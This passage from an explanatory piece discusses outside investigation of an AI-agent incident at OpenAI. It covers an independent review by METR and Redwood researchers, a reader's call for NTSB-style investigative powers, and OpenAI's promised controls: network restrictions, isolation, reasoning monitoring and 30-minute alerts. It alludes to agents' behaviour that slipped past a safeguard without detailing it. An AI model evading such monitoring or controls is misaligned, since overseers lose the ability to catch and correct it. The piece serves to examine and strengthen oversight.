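OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions. The investigation gave outsiders a check on the company's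 account, but it was short and covered an incident that everyone already knew about, so it did not test whether resident evaluators would find a missing safeguard by themselves.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, has when it investigates plane crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the reader wanted a law requiring them to grant it after serious incidents. An investigator with the legal power to demand records doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to get them.

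OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and use more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. According to CyberScoop, it also promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That would be a great improvement on eight weeks if the alert leads someone to act. On June 27, the staff on call received an alert, found the message board and decided that the test could continue. An embedded evaluator who disagreed would have needed the power to stop the test, or at least permission to tell someone outside the company that it was continuing.
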